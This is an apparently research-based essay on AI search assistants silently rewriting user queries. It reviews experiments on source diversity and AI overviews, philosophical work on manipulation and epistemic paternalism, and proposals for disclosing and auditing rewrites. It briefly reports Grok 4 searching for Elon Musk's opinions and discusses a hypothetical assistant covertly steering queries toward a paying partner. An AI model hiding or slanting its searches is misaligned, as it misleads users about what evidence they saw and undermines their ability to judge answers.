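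The researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics. They counted each article a reader opened and each AI answer on the reader's screen as one unit of consumption, and divided each unit among its topics. They defined the shared core as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

They measured breadth with the effective number of topics:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

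Here pᵢ is the share of a person's consumption that goes to topic i. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4. Someone who does 70% of their reading on one topic and 10% on each of three others scores about 2.6.

| Average per reader | Ordinary search | Search with AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of shared topics | 0.676 | 1.144 |
| Consumption of other topics | 0.687 | 1.339 |
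| Effective number of topics | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

Consumption of shared topics rose by 69%, which gave readers more in common. Consumption of other topics rose by 95%, so shared topics fell from about 50% to 46% of the total. Because total consumption grew, reading could become both more shared and more varied. The effective number of topics for each group as a whole was also higher with AI answers (46.4 versus 44.4).

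These results depend heavily on counting an AI answer as equal to an article. The answers account for 98% of the rise in shared consumption. They averaged roughly 120 words, about a tenth the length of an article, and counted even if the reader scrolled past them. Total consumption rose by 82% by this count, but by only 14% in words. When Lee and colleagues gave each answer half the weight of an article, shared consumption still rose by about 35%.

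Some of the added breadth may also come from how the researchers measured it. They determined an answer's topics by averaging those of the articles it cited, and five articles usually cover more topics than one. When they counted only the articles people opened, they found no detectable change in how broadly individuals read, although people opened articles on less popular topics.

The experiment measured topics, not viewpoints, so an article for a new immigration law and one against it would count as the same topic. The result is good evidence that AI answers don't have to narrow the subjects people encounter, at least within one newspaper's archive, but it doesn't show whether people saw more sides of any one subject.

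### Why the audits and the experiment can both be right

The audits found that different products give people different pages, and the experiment found that AI answers gave one newspaper's readers more topics in common. These findings are compatible. If half a population used one assistant and half used another, and the two assistants rarely cited the same page, people within each half could still have more topics in common than before.

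Different AI search products can cite very different sources. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, sent 15 questions about marketing software to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity, and 84.9% of the pairs of answers to the same question had no cited page in common. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the two companies' AI search on Chinese-language queries and found only 103 of 3,183 websites in common. However, Tannenbaum's questions covered only a small commercial field, and national differences in search existed long before AI.

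Overlap in the pages people see doesn't measure polarization or homogenized opinion. People can read different pages and reach the same conclusion, and they often disagree even when they accept the same facts. Neither the audits nor the Post experiment measured opinions, and Huang and colleagues explicitly make no claims about ideology or effects on users. Claims that AI search is polarizing society or making everyone think alike go well beyond this evidence.

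When many people see the same sources, those sources can also share a political slant. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated browsers to send neutral questions about the 2024 European and US elections to four search engines and two chatbots. In Europe, the search engines mentioned the far right more often than polls, past election results or news coverage would predict. In the United States, 83% of Google's results about election issues concerned topics that mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, the share was 62%. The other search engines were more balanced or favoured topics important to Democrats.

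A headline that warned about the far right would count as a mention, so a mention isn't necessarily an endorsement. A neutral result is also hard to define. A search engine could mention all parties equally or in proportion to their votes, their poll numbers or their news coverage, and each choice would make a different set of results look biased.

### Whether readers look past the answer

People who read only an AI summary gain little from a broad set of sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

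The gap in clicks remained after the researchers adjusted for features such as query length and whether the query was a question. Google tends to show overviews for longer queries and for questions, which people may ask for different reasons. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, with 1,000 users, in which overviews also substantially reduced clicks. The overviews therefore probably cause much of the drop in clicks.

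Not clicking a link doesn't show that someone accepted an answer uncritically, since a person who wanted a museum's opening hours has no reason to keep reading. People may also have read other pages first. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked people's browsing around their use of assistants such as ChatGPT. About 34% of sessions with an assistant included no other web page, compared with 19.5% of the same people's search sessions. But in another 18% of the assistant sessions, people visited other pages before using the assistant. The data come from browsers and leave out phone apps.

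Two experiments tested more directly whether the rest of the page protects people from a bad answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

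The summaries shifted attitudes even though they only contained information already on the page. On a six-point scale, people who saw a benefits summary were 0.375 points more favourable than people who saw no summary (d = 0.25). People who saw a harms summary were 0.398 points less favourable (d = 0.27). The effect was somewhat stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. A slanted summary can therefore shift attitudes even when the search results are balanced. However, participants couldn't click on any of the results to read further.

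In the other experiment, people could open real websites. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked 261 people to research a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. The researchers instructed the AI overview to give the wrong answer. One group also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but declined to answer the medical question.

| What people saw | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
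|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary results and a wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| The same, with a coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview reduced correct answers by almost 23 percentage points, even though nearly two-thirds of the people who saw it without the chatbot opened at least one result. The group that had the chatbot did a little better than the group that saw the wrong overview without it, but the experiment was too small to show whether the chatbot helped. The chatbot was meant to encourage checking, but people spent about three minutes on average talking to it and then opened fewer pages.

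In the ordinary results, excerpts suggesting "yes" were about twice as common as those suggesting "no", although the correct answer to two of the three questions was "no". This may be partly why a third of the people without an AI overview also got the answer wrong. Because the researchers made the overview wrong on purpose, the experiment measures how much people rely on overviews, not whether overviews make people less accurate overall. A correct overview might have improved accuracy by a similar amount.

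### How to isolate the effect of rewriting

These whole-system audits can't show how much of a difference comes from rewriting, because ranking and summarizing vary too. The Post experiment added an answer to an existing search and didn't vary how the query was written. Tannenbaum separates the chance that an answer cites a page into two parts:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page is exposed if it reaches the stage where the system chooses its citations. Two systems can cite a page equally often but expose it at different rates. If one exposes the page half the time and cites it in a fifth of those cases, and another exposes it a fifth of the time and cites it in half of those cases, both cite it in 10% of their answers. Rewriting affects how often a page is exposed, but so do the search index and the ranking.

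Some evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of the query's wording. In the brand audit by Monaco and colleagues, differences between queries could account for more than half of the drop in shared sources between buyer personas, though that comparison was not randomized. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". For Google's overviews, rank-biased overlap was 0.69 when the same query ran twice and 0.49 after an edit. Overlap fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary search and barely changed for Gemini, from 0.52 to 0.50. If such small edits can change an overview's sources this much, a real rewrite could plausibly change them more. But the researchers, not an AI system, made these edits, and Google may have rewritten the edited queries before searching.

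A cleaner experiment would vary only the query:

1. Researchers collect real requests from many people, along with any earlier conversation.
2. They prepare three queries for each request. One keeps the user's words and adds only what a search needs to make sense, one is the assistant's usual rewrite, and one is a deliberately broad rewrite.
3. They run all three at the same moment, with the same index, ranking method and number of results, and run each one twice to measure chance variation.
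4. They randomly assign each person to one kind of query. Half the people in each group see a plain list of results, and half see an answer that the same model writes from those results and the original request.
5. They measure viewpoints seen, pages opened, beliefs and factual accuracy, and measure beliefs and accuracy again several weeks later.

Among people who see lists of pages, any difference between the groups comes from how the query changes which pages appear. Comparing these people with those who see summarized answers would show whether the summary strengthens or cancels that effect.

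To measure diversity between people, the researchers would count the different pages each group sees and calculate the average overlap between its members' pages. The groups need to be the same size, because a larger group will see more pages whatever the assistant does. They also need to search during the same period. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two sets of pages from Google's overviews overlapped by only 18%, so a group that searched later could see different pages even if the rewriting stayed the same.

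## When silent rewriting undermines a user's autonomy

Silently rewriting a user's query might leave them better informed and still take away a choice they should have had. The concern is autonomy, a person's capacity to make decisions for reasons they recognize as their own. An experiment couldn't show whether hidden rewriting wrongs anyone, even if it measured exactly how much the rewriting changes beliefs. The most relevant philosophical work deals with hidden influence online, autocomplete, and interference in people's inquiries for their own good.

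### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives to consider, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening. Manipulation works only while its target is unaware of the influence or misunderstands it.

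Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing. Suppose instead that other friends know the person worries about gaining weight, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person decides not to drink and never learns of the plan. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the person agrees that not drinking is the better choice. Secretly broadening someone's search is similar, since it can show accurate pages for a good purpose without the user knowing why they appeared.

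An influence is hidden when it violates an assumption that people normally rely on, not merely when they can't explain every detail of it. Smokers can guess roughly why cigarette packs carry graphic warnings, so the warnings aren't a hidden influence. They would be if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require them so that smokers would take up drinking instead. People who use a search system assume, roughly, that it looks for what they asked about. Altering a query to favour a sponsor violates that assumption, but correcting a typo doesn't.

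In a shorter paper from the same year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the three philosophers add that an influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their decision. By this standard, the queries that Copilot lists under its chat answers are less hidden than ChatGPT's, which users can find only with technical skill or an add-on.

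Susser and colleagues also count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, which excludes much silent rewriting. A model can copy a user's mistaken assumption into a query without anyone planning to deceive the user, and a company may leave queries off the screen just to keep it uncluttered. By xAI's account, nobody told Grok 4 to look up Elon Musk's opinions, so those searches probably weren't manipulation in this sense. They could still skew the answer, so the case against silent rewriting can't depend on calling it manipulation.

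*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the shorter paper, argues that a person can also be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that a loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically. A hidden rewrite can plausibly reduce a person's control over one inquiry, but it is hard to believe that one altered restaurant search damages their capacity to run their own life.

### How autocomplete changes an inquiry

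Miller and Record argue in *Responsible epistemic technologies* that autocomplete changes how people inquire, as well as how fast they type. Users can't avoid seeing the suggestions, and may follow one into a line of inquiry they wouldn't have chosen. They may also give up when no suggestions appear, because they think there is nothing to find. For example, when a user typed "first woman in space", Google suggested adding "Ride". Sally Ride was the first American woman in space, but the first woman was the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova.

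A user who sees the word "Ride" can at least question it. But if an assistant silently searched for "first American woman in space", "Sally Ride" would look like a correct answer to the original question.

Miller and Record assign responsibility according to what each party can realistically do. A single searcher has almost no effect on the suggestions other people see, and usually doesn't know what that effect is. The company can change the system, so it bears most of the responsibility. Miller and Record also argued that algorithms couldn't judge which suggestions were harmful in context. Language models have since become much better at this, but the company still decides whether and how to use them. The reasoning about responsibility applies even more strongly to silent rewriting, because users can't check a query that the system doesn't show them.

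One proposal would have companies remove search suggestions that result from organized attacks, reinforce damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, or defame individuals. Its proponents answer the charge of censorship by arguing that anyone can still type the full query and get the same results. Silent rewriting removes this safeguard, because typing certain words no longer guarantees that the system will search for them.

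In *Justified belief in a digital age*, Miller and Record (2013) raised the concern that people who rely on systems with hidden workings may not be justified in the beliefs they form. This can happen when a search finds nothing, because how much people should learn from that result depends on the query.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that good evidence against a dietary supplement exists. If it does, a balanced search would find it 80% of the time, and a search for the supplement's benefits only 20% of the time. The search finds nothing. The chance that the evidence exists anyway is now:

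Balanced query: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

Benefits query: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

A user who asked a balanced question and didn't know the assistant had searched only for benefits would put the chance at 17% when it should be 44%. The user's reasoning would be sound but based on a false belief about which query ran.

### Interfering with people's inquiries for their own good

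The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991. As *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains, he used it for cases in which someone who controls a communication replaces the audience's judgment with their own to improve the audience's beliefs. His central example, according to Joshi (2025) in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury.

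Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives a more general definition. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- The person who interferes does not consult them about it.
- The purpose is to improve their beliefs or understanding.

A practice can meet these conditions without being wrong. For example, someone who is asked for the time and rounds it to the nearest five minutes meets them.

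Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such interference is sometimes justified because people are overconfident. People accept that others reason badly and need help, but tend to make an exception for themselves. If that is right, a button labelled "show me the other side" would probably attract mostly people who already look at both sides.

A mental shortcut isn't always a mistake. The opening chapter of *Epistemic Paternalism* gives an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. An urn contains 90% white balls and 10% black ones, and two people have to predict the colour of the next ball drawn. One examines every ball, predicts white, and is right 90% of the time. The other draws a single ball, predicts that the next will be the same colour, and is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The time saved may be worth the small loss of accuracy. Someone who runs one narrow query about a trivial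 matter may be making a similarly sensible choice, so one-sidedness alone isn't enough reason for a rewriter to correct the query.

The motive for rewriting a query also matters. Pritchard (2013) points out that seat belt laws may look purely paternalistic but also protect other people in the car. Similarly, a company might broaden political searches because it wants a less divided society. It would then be using the user's search to benefit other people, so it couldn't justify the rewriting solely by appealing to the user's own good.

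The courtroom comparison also supports silent rewriting less than it seems to. The rules of evidence are public, and the lawyers on both sides know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it. When an assistant rewrites a query without saying so, nobody on the user's side can argue against the change, because nobody there knows about it.

### The argument against silent rewriting

These ideas support the following argument:

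1. Choosing what to search for is part of making up one's own mind.
2. People are in control of making up their minds only if they can notice and evaluate the important influences on the process, or have authorized someone else to handle them.
3. A silent rewrite can be an important influence, because it can change what a person finds and believes.
4. Users can't easily notice a silent rewrite, so they can't evaluate it.
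5. Users have not authorized the rewrite.
6. Therefore, silent rewriting can undermine users' control over making up their own minds.

The experiments with hidden substitutions support the claim that rewriting can influence beliefs, and the participants' ratings suggest that people rarely notice it. The claims about control and authorization are more doubtful.

One objection to this argument is that no search is neutral. Miller and Record themselves argued in 2013 that selecting and ordering pages reflects value judgments. Few users know how a search engine ranks pages, although the ranking strongly affects what they read. If autonomy required every important influence to be open to inspection, all search engines would undermine it, and the argument would give no specific reason to object to rewriting.

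Premise 2 therefore has to be narrowed to require only that people can notice influences that depart from what they can reasonably assume. Most users know that a search engine chooses and orders pages, but they have less reason to expect it to search for something they didn't ask for. That may change as people learn how assistants work. Someone who knows that assistants write their own queries can allow for this in general, but still can't tell when a particular rewrite has gone wrong.

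Another objection is that users do authorize rewriting. A person who asks a librarian for help doesn't expect to approve every catalogue search, and much of the appeal of an assistant is that it does the searching. This seems right for most rewriting, since a user who types "What about decaf?" doesn't want the assistant to search for exactly those words.

When users delegate a search, they more clearly allow the assistant to choose how to answer their question than to change the question. A librarian asked how coffee affects the heart can look under "caffeine" and "cardiovascular disease" without asking permission. But if a reader asks for the case against nuclear power and the librarian returns with a balanced selection, the librarian has decided what the reader ought to be asking. A good librarian would at least mention this. The reader can also ask what the librarian looked up, but an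 AI assistant's users often can't.

It is not always clear whether a rewrite changes only the means of searching or the question itself. A user who types "Is coffee bad for my heart?" is asking about harm, but probably wants to decide whether to keep drinking coffee. Searching for "coffee and heart health" serves that goal better, but it is a slightly different question from the one the user typed.

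Literal queries can also mislead people, and searching for a follow-up chat message exactly as typed often returns little. An assistant that never rewrote queries would leave many users less able to pursue their own questions. This is a good reason to rewrite queries, but it doesn't justify hiding the rewrites from users.

Hiding a rewritten query, even a good one, keeps the user from correcting it or learning to ask a better question. Miller and Record note that autocomplete teaches people how to search by showing them common ways to word a query. In the same way, a patient who saw an assistant turn "heart flutters" into "atrial fibrillation" would learn the medical term, and could object if a doctor had already ruled that condition out.

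Listing every query under each answer would distract people who only want the answer. But the argument requires only that a user who wonders about a search can easily find out what the assistant did.

### Three tests for a rewrite

What remains of the argument applies to rewrites that go beyond what users have authorized and that they can't readily discover. Three questions help to identify them:

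1. Would the user endorse the change if told about it?
2. Can the user discover the change and undo it?
3. Whose aim does the change serve?

Asking about endorsement follows from the view of autonomy in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. In this view, people must in principle be able to reflect on their reasons and accept them as their own, though they don't have to reflect on every choice. But people may have no settled view to consult. Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) reports interviews about who should decide which suggestions to remove. Participants largely held the platforms responsible and expected them to remove hate speech and misinformation. They also valued access to diverse viewpoints, and found it hard to imagine how a company could balance that access with removing harmful suggestions.

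Whether users can discover a rewrite matters even when the company means well. In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Keith Harris describes epistemic domination as a situation in which one party can control the evidence available to another, but not the reverse. The imbalance exists even if the stronger party never uses its power or uses it only for good, as many parents and teachers do. Harris thinks some epistemic domination is almost inevitable. Users have some protection against it if they can see and reverse a rewrite. Being able to switch to a competitor also helps, but a user who never learns of a bad rewrite has no reason to switch.

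Companies rarely have a single motive for rewriting a query. Google benefits when it corrects a typo, since satisfied users come back. A better question about aims is whether the company would make the same change if its only gain were a satisfied user.

The tests can't be added into a score because the importance of one depends on the others. If practically everyone would endorse a change, it matters little whether users can see it. The more doubtful their endorsement is, or the more the company's interests differ from theirs, the more they need to be able to see and reverse it. The subject also matters. Susser and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate some outside influence on their shopping but should want less of it on their politics.

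### Four cases

| Change to the query | Would the user endorse it? | Can the user discover and undo it? | Whose aim does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "average home coast" becomes "average home cost" | Almost always | Yes, if a notice links back to the original | The user's |
| "restaurants near me" becomes "vegan restaurants near me" | Usually, if the preference is current | Partly, because the results give it away | The user's |
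| "nuclear energy is good" becomes "nuclear energy pros and cons" | It depends on why they asked | Not easily, if nothing on the screen mentions it | The user's, as the company understands it |
| "best running shoes" gains the name of a company's partner | Rarely | Not if the company hides it | The company's |

The spelling fix passes all three tests. A few users will have meant an unusual surname or product name that looks like a typo, and they can use the link to return to their original query.

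The restaurant search usually passes, but it relies on a remembered detail that may be outdated or irrelevant. For example, a vegan choosing a place for a group of friends may want to see every restaurant. This mistake is fairly easy to catch because a list of only vegan restaurants reveals the assumption, and the user can ask again. A remembered health worry, such as coffee causing palpitations, is more troublesome because the results may look ordinary, and the user may never suspect that an old remark affected the search. Whether a use of memory respects autonomy can therefore depend on how visible its effect is in the results.

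The shoe search fails all three tests. If the company deliberately conceals the change and it affects what people buy, it also fits the definition of manipulation in *Online Manipulation*. The quality of the partner's shoes would not be enough to justify the change, as the martini example shows. A clearly labelled advertisement for the same shoes would leave users free to discount it. This case is hypothetical, because the audits described earlier have not shown that any assistant steers its queries for payment.

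### The defence of benevolent broadening

The nuclear energy query is the hardest of the four because there is a serious argument that broadening it respects the user more than leaving it alone. Someone who types "nuclear energy is good" may well want to know whether it is. Few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they had written their queries to confirm a belief. A one-sided query is often a clumsy way of asking an open question. If the company knows this and still runs the query as typed, it gives many people one-sided evidence they didn't mean to ask for.

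Broadening also leaves the conclusion to the user. It adds evidence the user would have missed, unlike Goldman's judge, who removes evidence. In the hidden-query experiments, broader results didn't noticeably lower people's satisfaction. If Ahlstrom-Vij is right about overconfidence, offering a broader search as an option would miss many of the people who need it most.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give this defence some support, though not consistently. In one passage of *Online Manipulation*, they write that nudges (small changes to the setting in which people choose) are manipulative if they are hidden and exploit vulnerabilities. Hidden broadening corrects a weakness in how people search instead of exploiting it, so by that standard it isn't manipulative. Elsewhere they write that hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition, and they count the friends' articles about calories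 as manipulation although the articles helped. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they argue that even purely beneficent manipulation harms people by leaving them unable to understand their own decisions. But they accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, as when manipulation is the only way to save a life.

The main weakness of the defence is that the company would have to know a lot about each user. Joshi argues that each piece of evidence interacts with everything else a person knows, so improving someone's evidence on one point can distort their reasoning on another. Suppose a woman has spent an hour reading about the benefits of caffeine and then searches for "caffeine health risks" to get the other side. If the assistant changes her query to "caffeine health benefits and risks", about half of her results may repeat what she has already read, and she will see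 fewer pages about the risks. Her one-sided query would have made her reading as a whole more balanced. An assistant that has only the query can't distinguish her from someone who has read only warnings.

Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, was similarly wary of using epistemic paternalism against irrational beliefs during the Covid-19 pandemic. Aird called it "a sword without a hilt" because it might work but nobody can use it without serious risks.

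The defence also supports broadening much better than secrecy. Under Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, a paternalist acts without consulting people but doesn't have to keep the interference secret. An assistant could broaden a query automatically, tell the user, and offer the original search, much as Google does when it is very confident about a spelling correction. That would reach overconfident users while still letting anyone who meant exactly what they typed run that search. To justify secrecy, a company would have to show that a notice made broadening much less effective, which the experiments on hidden queries didn't test.

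Announcing the change would not settle every dispute about whether to make it. Some people would object to a broader search beforehand but be glad of it after reading the results. A paternalist gives more weight to the later judgment, while someone who puts autonomy first gives more weight to the earlier objection. The endorsement test doesn't determine which judgment counts. The question about aims doesn't help either, because both sides believe they are serving the user.

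The tests also don't establish how much weight accuracy should get. If someone searches for how to suck the venom out of a snakebite, an assistant has a strong reason to search for snakebite first aid instead, since the method is useless and the delay could be dangerous. It has much less reason to broaden a search for arguments against a new tax, because the user may want only those arguments, and the company has no special knowledge of what a balanced set would contain.

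## How rewriting can be disclosed, controlled and audited

Much of the objection to silent rewriting would disappear if assistants showed users what they had searched for. This would be easy, because an assistant already has the text of every query it sends. But it would help only if people read the queries and acted on them, and the evidence on whether they do is not very encouraging.

### Ways to show a rewrite

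In *Requesting OpenAI insight into search*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked how to see the exact queries that ChatGPT sends. The user argued that if ChatGPT turned "best BBQ in Texas" into "good rib restaurants", people could correct the search only if they knew about the change.

| Design | What someone who asked "Is coffee bad for my heart?" might see | What the company has to change |
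|---|---|---|
| List of queries | "Searched for: caffeine atrial fibrillation, coffee heart attack risk" | The screen |
| Marked changes | The same queries with the added words highlighted, and a note that "bad" was dropped | The screen, plus software that compares the request with the queries |
| Search on the original wording | A link reading "Search for exactly what I typed" | The search process, which must be able to skip the rewriter |

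Marking the changes saves users from comparing the texts themselves, but highlighting every new word wouldn't help much. In the earlier coffee fan-out example, the assistant added 14 of the 21 words, so most of the text would be highlighted. It would be more useful to mark only the words that tilt the question, such as "attack risk", or that come from memory.

Marking which words in a query came from the user's stored memory is hard, because a language model keeps no reliable record of why it produced a word. A company could instead generate the queries several times with memory on and several times with it off, then mark the words that appear only when memory is on.

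A link that searches for the user's original wording works well when the question is complete. A follow-up such as "What about decaf?" doesn't make sense by itself, so the link would have to search for the lightest rewrite that does, such as "decaf coffee heart".

### Whether people look at what an assistant shows them

The closest experimental evidence is about showing users sources, not queries. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a contested question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, after researching it with a chatbot that searched the web. One randomly chosen group saw no sources. The other four saw the same details about each source, but in different places: in a list they had to open, in a card that appeared when they pointed at a citation, below each answer, or in a sidebar next to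 the text.

People moved the cursor over the sources about 25 times on average when the details were always on the screen, but only four or five times when they had to open the list or point at a citation to see them. Average clicks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 per person, and most people never clicked. Even the cursor movements may overstate how much people read, since the cursor can pass over a card by accident when the card fills part of the screen.

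The always-visible displays had mixed effects on how much people thought they had learned. He and Liu estimated that these displays reduced self-reported learning when answers had few citations and increased it when they had many. Dividing the initial loss by the gain per citation gives the point where the effect changes direction:

Below each answer: 1.28 / 0.05 ≈ 26 citations

Sidebar: 1.93 / 0.08 ≈ 24 citations

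The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the policy they had researched, which none of the other displays did. A display meant to help people check an answer may have made the answer more persuasive. But the estimate of 1.89 (in log-odds, a measure of how likely a higher rating is) applies to a conversation with no citations, when the sidebar would have been empty. He and Liu's figures imply that the effect shrinks to about 0.4 at 25 citations, though this decline was not statistically significant. They also adjusted for how long people spent and how often they used the sources, both of which the display could have changed, so the estimates may not capture its full effect.

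Showing users the queries might work better than showing them the sources, because five short queries take only a few seconds to read and require no clicks. But people who notice a slant may not correct for it. For example, warnings about biased writing suggestions did not reduce the suggestions' effect on opinions.

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if hardly anyone reads it, because a few readers can find a problem that affects everyone. Grok 4's searches were visible, so a few users discovered that it was looking up Elon Musk's opinions, and xAI changed the model's instructions soon afterwards. An average click rate doesn't measure this benefit, which depends on the queries being available to everyone.

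### Controls that users have to choose

Leung and Urminsky proposed a "Search Broadly" button that would show a wider range of results, the opposite of Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button. In a survey of 101 people, 84% expressed interest in using it. The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval is about 77 to 91%), but the larger problem is that people who express interest in a hypothetical button may not use a real one. When Pothirattanachaikul offered people a real box of related questions, only about 20% clicked it.

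A control's label can also mislead users. Leung and Urminsky note that the AI version of Bing had a "more balanced" option, which set the balance between a friendly and an informative style but did not broaden the content. Someone might have chosen it expecting to see both sides of an issue.

A button also leaves ordinary search as the default. Leung and Urminsky argue that search engines have in effect made narrow search the default by aiming for relevance, and they cite a large body of research showing that defaults affect behaviour. Broadening searches automatically and telling the user avoids that problem but is more intrusive, so a company would need better evidence that it helps.

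Memory controls have a similar weakness, because people won't think to turn memory off unless they suspect it affected a search. The user on OpenAI's forum gave the example of someone who looks up medical information for a relative and gets results based on the searcher's own details. Turning memory off entirely would prevent that mistake but would also remove details the user wants in other searches. A button beside each answer could instead repeat only that search without memory, and the user could compare the two answers to see what difference memory made.

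An assistant can also ask the user a clarifying question before it searches. If someone asks whether coffee is bad for their heart, the assistant could ask if they have high blood pressure to find out whether the study of people with severe hypertension is relevant. Asking about every request would be tiresome, so the assistant could instead run two plausible queries first and ask only if they lead to different answers. The question needs careful wording, because one like "Are you worried about palpitations?" could plant a concern the user didn't have. These design ideas are reasonable but need testing with real users.

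### Prompts and search tips

Another approach is to help people ask better questions. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat search tool that reminds people about every two and a half minutes to open a source, ask a follow-up question, write down their own thoughts or consider a neglected perspective. The tool is designed not to propose queries. The 146 participants had up to 25 minutes to research either whether under-16s should be banned from social media or whether students should be allowed to listen to music during exams. Some used the tool with reminders and others without.

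The researchers measured how widely each person's queries ranged. They converted each query into an embedding vᵢ, averaged a person's embeddings to get a centre c, and calculated the average distance from that centre:

D = (1/n) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, c))

A person who repeated the same query would score 0. On the music question, the average score was 0.28 without reminders and 0.34 with them (p = 0.045). On the social media question, the averages were 0.23 and 0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Singh and colleagues suggest that the reminders work better on less familiar and less controversial topics. If so, they would help least on familiar, controversial topics, where one-sided searching is most worrying.

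Some of the rise on the music question may be an effect of the formula. If any two of a person's queries have the same similarity ρ, the score becomes:

D = 1 − √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

D grows with the number of queries, n, even if the queries are no more varied. With ρ at 0.4, going from six queries to nine raises D from 0.29 to 0.32. People researching music averaged 5.95 queries without reminders and 9.25 with them, so extra queries alone could explain a good part of the difference in D. Asking more questions may be useful in itself, but the increase was not statistically significant.

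The reminders also made people more confident in their final opinions when the results for both topics were combined. This would be an improvement only if their opinions were also better founded. Singh and colleagues tested what participants had learned but left the analysis of that test for later work.

Search tips have done no better. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed search records that Aslett and colleagues collected. People who believed a false article had written queries that shared more words with its headline. The researchers then asked 200 people to check a recent misleading article with a search engine. Most participants saw one of four tips, such as using their own words or reading all the results before writing a query.

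The tips had no detectable effect on the reliability of the sites people found, which averaged 90.4 out of 100 without a tip and between 90.3 and 91.9 with one (p = 0.93). Of the people told to read all the results, 77.8% recognized the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. With about 40 people per group and four tips to compare, chance could have produced that gap. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that some people thought they didn't need advice. Participants also averaged fewer than 1.5 queries each, so they had little opportunity to improve on their first one.

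Silent rewriting also limits search training, because learning to write careful, neutral queries has less effect if an assistant replaces them. Developers can instead instruct the assistant to look for contrary evidence, though this had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's tests.

### A protocol for auditing a rewriter

An audit can measure how an assistant rewrites requests without relying on users to notice the changes. The basic method is to keep the question the same, change one thing about the person asking, and compare the queries the assistant writes.

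| Version | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Baseline | "Is coffee bad for my heart?" |
| Worried | The same question, plus "I think it probably is." |
| Reassured | The same question, plus "I think it's probably fine." |
| Persona | The same question, plus "I have severe high blood pressure." |
| Memory | The baseline question, with the blood pressure detail stored in memory |
| Unrelated memory | The baseline question, with a stored detail such as "plays the cello" |

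The last version shows whether the mere presence of a stored detail affects the queries. Comparing the persona and memory versions shows whether the assistant treats a remembered detail differently from one the user has just mentioned.

The audit would then proceed as follows:

1. Collect neutral questions on a range of subjects, including some where the evidence clearly favours one side.
2. Write all six versions of each question.
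3. Run the versions in random order over the same few hours, with the same model, location and settings, and start a new conversation each time.
4. Repeat each version at least ten times.
5. Save every query in order, with any limits on date or website, the pages retrieved and cited, and the final answer. Count runs in which the assistant didn't search at all.
6. Have people who don't know which version produced each query rate its direction.
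7. Run the saved queries through a single search engine at fixed settings, so that the differences between the lists of pages come from the queries and not from other parts of the assistant.

Auditors can score the change of meaning as one minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the request and the query, much as Singh and colleagues did for pairs of queries and centres. This catches a change of subject but may miss a change of stance, because "coffee heart risks" and "coffee heart benefits" could be about equally close to the request. Raters should also judge whether a good answer to the query would answer the user's question. The share of words in common, which Elsweiler and colleagues measured with the Jaccard index, can show whether the assistant is copying a loaded phrase.

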